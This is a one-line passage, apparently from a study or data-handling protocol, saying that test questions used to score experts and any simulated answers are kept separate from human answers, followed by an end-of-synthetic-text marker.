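- any test questions used to score experts, and any simulated answers, kept apart from the human ones
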